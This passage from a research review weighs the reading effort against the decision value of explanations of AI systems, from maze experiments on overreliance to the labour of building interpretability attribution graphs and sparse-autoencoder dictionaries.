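Here p is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, and q is the amount by which reading raises the reader's chance of catching a wrong answer. L is the loss if nobody catches the error, t is the reading time, and w is the value of a minute of the reader's time.

In an invented example, a coding agent proposes a repair that has a 5% chance of being faulty. A faulty repair that reaches customers costs $1,000. The developer who checks the repairs would catch 20% of the faulty ones without help, and 60% after spending ten minutes reading a behaviour model of the agent. With the developer's time at $1 a minute, reading costs $10 and prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.4 × $1,000 = $20. The table shows how the result changes when one of the numbers does.

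| Situation | Expected loss prevented | Cost of reading | Worth reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $20 | $10 | Yes |
| A faulty repair costs only $300 | $6 | $10 | No |
| Only 2% of repairs are faulty | $8 | $10 | No |
| A faulty repair costs $300, but the developer checks five repairs after one reading | $30 | $10 | Yes |

The same rule applies to extra detail. Suppose reading ten more states takes the developer another four minutes and raises the chance of catching a fault from 60% to 62%. If a missed fault costs $1,000, the extra states prevent an expected loss of $1 per repair, so they are worth reading only if the developer goes on to check more than four repairs.

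The third row implies that checking each answer becomes less worthwhile as an agent becomes more reliable, even though each remaining mistake does as much harm as before. Some overreliance can therefore be a reasonable choice for someone with limited time.

The rule also needs a correction for false alarms, because an explanation can lead people to reject right answers. If reading makes the developer reject an extra 5% of the good repairs, and each costs $100 to redo, the expected cost is 0.95 × 0.05 × $100 = $4.75. This is almost a quarter of the $20 benefit, because good repairs are much more common than faulty ones.

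A company could estimate most of these numbers from its own records. Estimating q is harder because it depends on the reader and the explanation, and readers have to decide whether to start reading before they know how much they will learn.

### Attention as an investment

Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, studied a similar decision in people who use computers. Many programs can automate a tedious job, but setting up the automation takes effort and may fail. In his attention investment model, which Blackwell (2002) set out in *First Steps in Programming*, people weigh four things:

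- **Cost** is the attention needed to get the work done.
- **Investment** is the attention a person spends now in the hope of a reward.
- **Pay-off** is the attention this will save later.
- **Risk** is the chance that the pay-off never comes, or that the investment causes extra work.

Blackwell's example is a document in which the same spelling mistake occurs several times. The writer can correct each one by hand, which is safe but takes an unknown amount of time, or use search and replace, which is fast but may change the wrong words. In Blackwell's computer simulation, the writer first looks over some of the text and the scrollbar to estimate how long the job is, and starts to act when further looking no longer seems worth the attention. Thinking about the choice also takes attention, so the simulated writer may never seriously consider an option that looks demanding or risky at first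 sight.

*Investment of Attention as an Analytic Approach to Cognitive Dimensions* (Blackwell and Green, 1999) gives examples closer to reading. Someone who loses track of the characters in *War and Peace* may stop to draw a family tree, because hundreds of pages remain. But software users often ignore the help files even when a feature described there would save them work. They can't be sure the feature exists, and looking for it might take longer than doing the job by hand.

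A developer who opens a large graph of an agent's behaviour faces much the same problem as the user with the help files. The answer may not be in the graph, and the developer can only find out by reading it. A clear statement of what a behaviour model covers would reduce the risk of reading it without finding the answer, even if the model stayed the same length.

Blackwell and Green also point out that when many people are involved, the person who invests the attention is often not the one who benefits. A builder who spends a day making a graph easier to read may save a hundred developers an hour each. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (2023) discusses what happens to Blackwell's model when generative AI makes automation almost effortless. The paper is about programming, but the question also matters for explanations, because a language model can write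 a ten-page account of an agent in seconds, while a person still needs as long as ever to read it.

The attention investment model is more useful for understanding why people don't read than for deciding whether they should. It deals with the effort and benefit people expect, and those expectations may be wrong. Blackwell tested the simulation only on the spelling task. Nobody can directly observe a unit of attention, and Kulesza and colleagues, who drew on the model for their questionnaire score, relied on readers' opinions instead.

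### Mazes with an unreliable helper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) varied the effort and benefit of checking an AI's answers and observed how people responded. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations don't stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. The researchers suspected that the explanations in those experiments saved too little work. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the ingredients, checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the calories oneself.

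In their five studies, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some people saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path to it, either highlighted on the maze or written out beside it as "left, up, right" and so on. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully could catch the mistake.

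The table gives the main differences in overreliance estimated by the researchers' statistical models. A positive number means people accepted more wrong answers in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
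| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path, against highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent, against 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The first study, with 340 people, varied the difficulty of the task. Highlighting the path produced a clear reduction in overreliance only on the hard mazes. If the estimates are on a log-odds scale, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, highlighting cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer on those mazes to less than a fifth. The researchers had also expected an effect on the medium mazes, and the estimate points in that direction. But the three intervals overlap a good deal, so the evidence that highlighting helps on hard mazes is stronger than the evidence that its benefit grows with difficulty.

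For the second study, the researchers showed the written path to 170 more people and compared them with the people from the first study who had seen it highlighted. Both versions contain the same steps, but a reader of the written one has to trace them through the maze. People accepted more wrong answers with the written path, and an exploratory analysis found it no better than a bare suggestion. Because the information was identical, this is good evidence that reading effort itself matters. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned people to the two versions at the same time.

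The third study tested how far overreliance could fall, using 31 more people on the hard mazes. For 16 of them, the highlighted path stopped where the AI crossed a wall, and for the other 15 it turned blue at that point. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong answer, but with so few people the true rate could still be several per cent. Real systems could rarely offer such help, because an AI that could locate its mistake could usually correct it.

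In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger, as the break-even rule predicts. The first study could not rule out that people had tried to check the hard mazes and failed. In the fourth, the mazes were equally hard under both bonuses, so at least part of the overreliance must have come from a lack of effort.

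Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people choose strategically whether to check an AI's answer. That is a fair reading of their maze results, but the results may not carry over to behaviour models. A path through a maze lets people verify the answer without knowing anything about the AI, whereas a graph of how an agent usually behaves can't prove that the agent's latest repair is right and can only help people decide where to look. The researchers also note that real explanations are seldom as good as the ones in their study.

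### The price of an explanation

The fifth study tried to measure how much an explanation is worth to its user. It adapted cognitive effort discounting, a psychology method that measures how much pay people will give up for an easier task. Participants chose between solving a maze without the AI's path for 100 credits and solving one with it for fewer credits. The offer with the path started at 50 credits and was meant to rise when a participant rejected it and fall when they accepted it, until they had no preference between the options. The explanation's value was 100 minus the final offer after five choices.

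Vasconcelos and colleagues give this formula for the next offer:

- Rₜ₊₁ = (Rₜ + 100) / 2 if the person chose the harder option
- Rₜ₊₁ = (Rₜ + Rₜ₋₁) / 2 if the person chose the explanation

Rₜ is the current offer, with R₀ = 0 and R₁ = 50. The printed formula doesn't quite do what the researchers describe. The table compares it with a standard binary search, which always halves the range that could contain the answer. The example is an invented participant who takes the explanation whenever it pays more than 70 credits, and so values it at 30.

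| Choice | Offer by the printed formula | Participant picks | Offer by binary search | Participant picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Harder option | 50 | Harder option |
| 2 | 75 | Explanation | 75 | Explanation |
| 3 | 62.5 | Harder option | 62.5 | Harder option |
| 4 | 81.25 | Explanation | 68.75 | Harder option |
| 5 | 71.88 | Explanation | 71.88 | Explanation |
| Final offer | 76.56 | | 70.31 | |

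The binary search gives a value of 29.7 credits, which is nearly right, while the printed formula gives 23.4. After the fifth choice, the printed formula raises the offer, although the participant has just accepted a lower one. For someone who took the explanation every time, the final value would be 67 credits with the printed formula and 98 with the binary search. If the experiment used the formula as printed, it underestimated how much the most eager participants valued explanations.

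Each of the study's two comparisons involved 38 people. Highlighted paths were worth 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% credible interval 5 to 29). On medium mazes, they were worth 19 credits more than written paths (10 to 28). These figures are differences, so they don't show what any one explanation was worth in total.

The paper also describes the harder option inconsistently, in some places as solving the maze alone and in others as solving it with only the AI's suggestion. If people worked alone, they gave up credits for the suggestion as well as the path. This matters little when comparing highlighted and written paths, because the alternative was the same for both, but it matters more when comparing easy and medium mazes, because a suggestion is probably worth more when the maze is harder.

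The credits reflect both effort and expected accuracy, because participants earned them only for correct answers. Suppose someone expects to be right 80% of the time without the path and 95% of the time with it. Even if that person didn't mind the effort, 84 credits with the path would be about as good as 100 without it. The explanation would then be worth 16 credits only because it improves the odds of earning credits. This combined value is useful for the break-even rule, but it can't show how much of the value comes from easier reading.

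The sums were also tiny. On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the advantage of highlighting over writing came to about 2 cents per maze. On easy mazes, 100 credits were worth 5 cents, so the difference between easy and medium mazes is larger in money than in credits. People may behave differently for a few cents in a game than they would in an hour of paid work.

### Which details people keep in mind

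People can also save effort after they start reading, by ignoring some of what they see. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people do this efficiently. They call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal, and define its value as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is the construal, a simplified picture of the situation, and π_c is the best plan for someone who believes that picture is complete. U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real situation, and C(c) is the number of details the person has to keep in mind. For instance, someone who plans to pull a coffee table across the room may leave the couch out of the picture and then trip over it. Tripping lowers U(π_c), even though the plan was perfect for the room they imagined.

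In an invented maze with seven obstacles, a person gets one penalty point for each step and one for each obstacle they keep in mind. If they ignore all the obstacles when planning, they keep bumping into them and take 20 steps. Keeping the largest obstacle in mind reduces this to 12 steps, for a total of 13 points. Adding a second obstacle saves only half a step, so the total rises to 13.5. Keeping all seven in mind saves no more steps and raises the total to 18.5. The person therefore does best by keeping only one obstacle in mind, even though the route is half a step longer than it would be with all seven.

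Ho and colleagues tested whether people do something similar. In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They gave clearly higher ratings to the obstacles that the theory predicted they would keep in mind.

To test whether people simply notice whatever is close to their route, the researchers designed mazes with obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but were far from the best one. They then asked 78 people which of two places had contained an obstacle, and the theory again predicted what people remembered. The theory still predicted this after the researchers took into account the answers of two other groups, one that had only looked at the same patterns and one that had followed a marked trail through the mazes without having to plan.

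In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. People more often uncovered the obstacles that the theory picked out, and looked at them for longer. The researchers compared the theory with ten other possible influences, such as an obstacle's distance from the route. On all nine measures of attention and memory, leaving out the theory's predictions worsened the statistical model's fit more than leaving out almost any other influence.

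This is strong evidence that people drop details that don't affect what they plan to do, at least in small mazes. The formula's measure of effort has weaker support. Ho and colleagues assumed that every obstacle takes the same effort to keep in mind, but Lage and colleagues found that a new concept in an explanation slows readers much more than an extra line. The theory also doesn't explain how people find the best picture. The researchers' program tried all 128 combinations of seven obstacles, which nobody thinks people do. With 43 states, the number of combinations would be nearly nine trillion.

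The reader of a long report may have to read a page to discover that it was unnecessary, whereas someone looking at a maze can see every obstacle at once. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that the earlier human studies used simple settings, and applies the idea to driving. A driver who thinks only about the car being overtaken may crash into another one. In both the mazes and the driving example, a detail is valuable because of the bad plans it prevents.

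### Short causal claims and useful ones

Whereas Ho and colleagues studied what people leave out of their own thinking, Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, asked what people are willing to leave out of a causal claim. They measured the loss in bits, by subtracting the information that a shorter description of the cause gives about the effect from the information that a detailed description gives. The probabilities in this calculation describe what happens when someone changes the cause, as in causal abstraction.

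Participants in the first two experiments read about tests on invented insects, mushrooms and rocks. In one story, larvae of an insect called the Bricofly grew up in tanks that were either warm or cold, and either humid or dry. Only 1% of the larvae from cold tanks developed blue wings. Participants then rated statements for use in a summary of the results, including the short claim that a warm tank causes blue wings and the more detailed claim that a warm, humid tank does.

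| Blue wings, warm and humid tank | Blue wings, warm and dry tank | Bits lost by the short claim | People who rated the short claim higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 85% | 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 98% | 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 55% | 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 85% | 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 98% | 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

The first three rows come from an experiment with 450 people and the rest from one with 483. On average, people rated the short claim higher when it lost no information, and they favoured it less as it lost more. But the preference was weak. Even when humidity made no difference, most people didn't rate the short claim higher. The two claims also differ by only one word in this story, so saved reading time can hardly explain the small preference for the shorter one.

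A fourth experiment separated how much information was lost from how useful that information was. In one of its two stories, people had to stock a pharmacy with headache medicines. Medicines with type 1 of a substance called Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, those with type 2 helped 70%, and those with another substance, Psylo, helped 1%. Some people had to stock every medicine that helped at least 50% of patients, so the type of Reptol didn't matter to them. For others the threshold was 80%, so they needed to stock medicines with type 1 but not those with type 2.

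Kinney and Lombrozo calculate the value of lost information by comparing the best decisions someone can make with the detailed description and with the short one. Suppose the four kinds of medicine are equally common and each correct decision earns one point. With the 80% threshold, someone who knows the kind always decides correctly. Someone who knows only whether a medicine contains Reptol is right half the time when it does and always right when it doesn't, which averages 0.75 points. The lost detail is therefore worth 0.25 points per decision. With the 50% threshold it is worth nothing, although the same number of bits is lost.

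People's ratings matched this difference. With the 50% threshold, they rated "Reptol" and "type 1 Reptol" about equally as the cause of the improvement, but with the 80% threshold they clearly preferred the detailed claim. The final analysis covered 372 people and excluded 408 others who failed comprehension checks, but including everyone gave similar results. In a fifth experiment, 400 people wrote what they had learned in their own words, and they left out the type more often when it made no difference to their decisions.

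This solves part of a problem with the information bottleneck, which gives a rare but important event no more weight than a rare trivial one. A builder who knows the reader's decisions can value each detail by the decisions it improves. Kinney and Lombrozo also prove that their value of lost information equals the number of bits lost when a person only wants to predict the effect and the score rewards accurate probabilities in the right way. However, they don't include a penalty for length, so their theory can measure what a shorter claim loses but not whether the saved effort makes up for it.

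People may also want more detail when they ask about a single event. Kinney and Lombrozo describe experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues (2017) in which people preferred concrete explanations even when the extra detail didn't help predict the outcome. Kinney and Lombrozo suspect that explaining one event is a different task from finding a general pattern. If so, a reader who asks why an agent deleted a file yesterday may want details that would be unhelpful in a graph of its usual behaviour.

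### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from it

People don't always know what an explanation would do for them, so what they choose to read can be a poor guide to how much detail to include. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked people to act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans, with an AI that predicted the risk of default. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't White, people were more likely to overrule it. But people whose bonus depended on repayment tended to avoid the explanations while still asking for the predictions.

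*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of Chan's work, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. When the researchers replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, the two payment groups avoided explanations at nearly the same rate, so reading effort can't account for the difference between the groups when demographic details were shown. Some people seem to have avoided explanations because they might learn that the profitable choice was unfair. An explanation that changes a reader's decision can be very valuable to the borrower even if the reader would rather not see it.

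A second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. The AI had labelled a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate, which is no sign of risk.

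This news should have made the explanation more valuable. If the explanation showed that the gap was the reason for the label, participants would know the label was probably wrong, and if it showed another reason, they would have no such cause for doubt. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers led people through the reasoning. Perhaps people felt they already knew enough about the gap, and didn't see that the explanation would help them use what they knew. Developers could make the same mistake, since they often know things about a program that would help them use a graph of the agent's behaviour.

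People will also pay for an explanation for reasons other than its help with a decision. *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), the registered plan for the payment experiment, separates that help from curiosity and a wish to feel in control. A designer who measures only willingness to pay, as in the maze study, can't tell these motives apart.

People's dislike of effort can also mislead designers. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that used "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. The forcing reduced overreliance, but people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. It also made them reject more of the AI's correct answers. These rejections are the false alarms in the break-even rule.

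The benefit of an explanation is sometimes negative. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. Those who saw an AI's reasons could make worse decisions than those who saw only its recommendation. When an explanation has this effect, q in the break-even rule is below zero, and making the text shorter or easier to read won't make it worth reading.

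### What reading about a real agent is worth

These experiments show that researchers can measure the effort and benefit of reading on one scale, at least for small tasks where someone chooses between a few credits and an easier maze, or names a price for one fact about a loan. The values are subjective because they describe what people will give up for an explanation, which may be more or less than it will save them. None of the experiments measured whether reading a behaviour model of a deployed agent prevents enough damage to justify the time.

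In the small study by Jyu and colleagues, people looking for coding agents' runs with certain features found far more of them in ten minutes with graphs of the runs than with a text viewer. But it isn't known how often finding such a run leads to a better agent or prevents a faulty repair.

To measure this, researchers could give developers a set of an agent's repairs, some with planted faults, along with a small graph, a large graph or no graph. They would count the faults each group catches, the good repairs it rejects and the minutes it spends. The company that uses the agent could then supply the costs of faults and delays. The experiment would produce most of the numbers in the break-even rule and show directly whether the extra states in the large graph are worth the time spent reading them.

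How many times a developer can reuse what they learned would still be uncertain. A graph describes an agent as it was when someone recorded its runs, and a new language model or set of tools can change the agent's behaviour. A graph that takes an hour to read may be worth reading if the agent stays the same for a year, but not if it changes every week.

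## Detail and labour in explaining neural networks from the inside

A graph of recorded actions shows what an agent does, but not what inside the agent leads to its choices. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the answer in the neural network itself. Their explanations could include an enormous amount of detail, because a language model performs billions of calculations for every word it writes. Several research groups have reported how many hours or dollars it takes to produce an explanation.

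### Features and circuits

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activity. In a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each list has 768 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because networks represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, and so spread each concept over many numbers.

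A feature is a direction in this activity (a fixed pattern across many of the numbers) that stands for something, such as Texas or the start of a quotation. A circuit is the features behind one behaviour and the connections between them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, uses to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The network also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation through Texas is incomplete even for this question.

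### One broad feature or several narrow ones

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of features and rewrites each list of activity values as a sum of a few entries. Training rewards it for recreating the list accurately and penalises it for using many entries at once. One dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active for a given token.

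Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses how many entries its dictionary has. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature often becomes several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, mention an earlier dictionary with dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases a broad one would cover, so that the broad feature comes to mean something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

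Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested how narrow such features can be. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature covered only some of them. Features became less general as the dictionary grew. Yet larger dictionaries also recreated the network's activity better, and their individual features scored higher on automated tests of interpretability. No size is obviously right, because a larger dictionary misses less of what the network does but breaks up the concepts a reader cares about.

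### Choosing a size by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing. Suppose someone uses the dictionary as a code to send a friend the network's activity for one token. For each active feature, the message must identify the entry and give its strength. The length is at most about

bits per token = L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the number of entries in the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features, but it takes more bits to identify each one. Among dictionaries that recreate the activity equally well, the rule picks the one with the shortest messages.

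The table compares the GPT-2 dictionary with two extremes, allowing 7 bits for each strength. At one extreme, the message lists all 768 numbers. At the other, the dictionary has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens.

| Description | Active entries | Size of dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the numbers | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
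| One entry for every text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied 7 by 1,999, whereas their formula adds the two. The autoencoder still has the shortest message, but its advantage over the enormous dictionary is much smaller than they report. They acknowledge that the comparison also favours the autoencoder, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the activity and the other two lose nothing.

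The formula leaves out the dictionary because the sender transmits it only once. That omission is reasonable for a computer that processes billions of tokens, but a person who reads a handful of circuits has to learn what every feature in them means. Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slow readers far more than extra lines do.

The rule gave sensible results in a test on images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes and compared those with the same error. Features in narrow dictionaries looked like small spots, and features in very wide ones looked like whole digits copied from the data. In the dictionary with the shortest messages, they looked like pen strokes, which can be parts of several digits. The researchers judged the features by eye and didn't test whether strokes helped people understand the network better.

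The rule also determines when splitting features is worthwhile. In an invented example, 10% of texts are about Texas and 10% are about law. A dictionary could have one feature for each topic, or three features: Texas law, Texas without law, and law without Texas.

| Texts about both topics | Bits with two features | Bits with three features | Average active, two features | Average active, three features |
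|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 9% | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Training that only minimises the number of active features would favour the split in both rows, but minimising description length favours it only in the second row, where the topics nearly always occur together. As with the information bottleneck, the result depends on frequency, so a rare combination gets no feature of its own even if it is dangerous.

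Ayonrinde and colleagues also showed that a hierarchy can shorten the messages. The code can first record whether a text is about an animal and, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird, instead of using separate features for "bird" and "other animal". If 20% of texts are about animals and half of those are about birds, the hierarchy takes 0.92 bits per text on average instead of 0.94.

Applying the rule means training and comparing many autoencoders, which takes a lot of computation. The following year, Ameisen and colleagues trained their dictionaries with a penalty on active features instead of using the rule. But they too concluded that a single flat list of features is probably the wrong tool, because people need different levels of abstraction at different times. They point to two newer approaches: "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and "meta"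 autoencoders, which are designed to find what related features have in common.

### From a network to a readable graph

Ameisen and colleagues' own method produces an attribution graph, which traces how a network arrived at one token of its answer. It has six steps:

1. Train a dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it recreates the results of the calculations that the network carries out on each token. Putting it in place of those calculations gives a replacement model.
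2. Correct the replacement model for one prompt. The researchers add whatever the dictionary missed as "error nodes", and copy the original network's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on.
3. Draw a graph of the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible answers. Each arrow gives the amount that one node contributes to another.
4. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the answer.
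5. Group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".
6. Suppress or strengthen these groups in the original network, and check whether the effects match the graph.

Without the correction in step 2, the best replacement model for an 18-layer test network predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the network's confidence was above 80%. With the correction, the outputs always match, but the replacement may still compute them differently, which is why step 6 is needed.

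Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 arrows. The next table shows four versions of the graph for a prompt in which the network completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or removed nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score | Score lost per ten nodes removed since the row above |
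|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | n/a |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.043 |

The first hundred removals each lose little, but by the last row each removal loses about ten times as much. These figures give no particular reason to stop at 55 nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

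Grouping features then shortens the graph further. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers merged the three because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt. In a prompt about digital cameras, merging them might hide a useful difference. The researchers tried several automatic ways of grouping, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

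The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still, leaving out features that are necessary but "boring", such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how complete these diagrams are, so the score of 0.70 applies to the pruned graph that researchers work with, not to the diagrams that most readers see.

### What a finished graph costs

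Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For those prompts, a trained person can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one to two hours. Testing that picture takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, estimates that the work takes a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

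If unsuccessful prompts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours of work before testing. The actual time may be lower, since researchers can give up early on a hopeless graph. The estimate that a quarter of prompts succeed is also rough, and it may not hold for other prompts because the researchers chose these themselves.

Training the dictionary takes additional computing time. For Google's Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one high-end AI chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Every later graph of the same network can reuse the dictionary, so the training time per graph falls as people make more graphs.

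Some failures come from what the method leaves out, so more hours of reading would not fix them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B, 1945, when asked when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it doesn't show how the network identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns copied in step 2. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. Researchers from five organisations have reproduced and extended the original work, with results on the website Neuronpedia.

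### Language models do the grouping

Since late 2025, several research teams have automated the grouping of features, which Ameisen and colleagues did by hand. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, run the network on a few extra prompts about the concepts in question and use fixed rules to group features that respond alike. In 44,596 interventions on a small Gemma model, their groups did better than both random groups and groups of equally influential features.

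Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole process, from tracing the circuit to describing it in words. Their program groups neurons that depend on the same parts of the prompt and have the same effects on the answer. A language model then describes each group. A second language model uses the description to predict the group's behaviour, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour.

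An expert and a language model each described eight groups in the Dallas circuit of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For descriptions of what activates the groups, the expert scored 0.78 on average and the language model 0.77. For descriptions of how the groups affect the answer, the expert scored 0.65 and the language model 0.81. The comparison probably favours the language model, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts and another language model did the scoring. A description that helps a program predict a group's behaviour may also be hard for a person to use.

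Arora and colleagues still chose the number of groups by hand. The groups were more coherent when there were 64 of them than when there were 16, but 64 is a lot for a person to read. Their diagram shows only the 50 strongest connections. Most groups made little difference to the answer when switched off one at a time, but switching off one group for Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

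Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler method. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. The same work takes a researcher one to two hours.

The researchers compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs. In the feature test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the text test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group.

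| Who formed the groups | Features grouped | Groups | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, 200 most influential features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | n/a | n/a | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The text test is the fairer comparison, because the feature test uses the same kind of descriptions that GPT-5 mini sorted, whereas people had other information to go on. On the text test, the two are about equal.

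GPT-5 mini formed about eight groups whether it sorted 89 features or 208. This isn't evidence that eight is the natural number, because its instructions were to form groups from the 50 most influential features and add new groups only rarely after that. Patel and colleagues have automated the labour of grouping, but the level of detail still depends on a choice people made when writing the instructions.

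For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. GPT-5 mini could have guessed from the question that there should be such a group, so the researchers also changed the groups' activity in the network. Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, which shows that they help produce the answer. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had found.

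Patel and colleagues also used the method to search for surprises. They labelled 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a stronger language model rate how interesting each graph was, read the top ten themselves, and found two worth reporting. In one, the network continued the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the sentence doesn't mention water, and the network went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

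Labelling the 1,000 graphs at 5 cents each would cost about $50, while doing it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. People can then spend their time checking a few promising cases. But nobody knows how many interesting graphs the ratings missed, and a developer looking for a rare fault would need to know that.

### Smaller circuits in less capable networks

Researchers can train a network that is simpler to explain, instead of simplifying the explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

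The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its error below a fixed limit, then counted the remaining connections. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that were equally good at predicting code.

The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, with none grouped or left out. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. At the end of the string, the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to choose the closing one.

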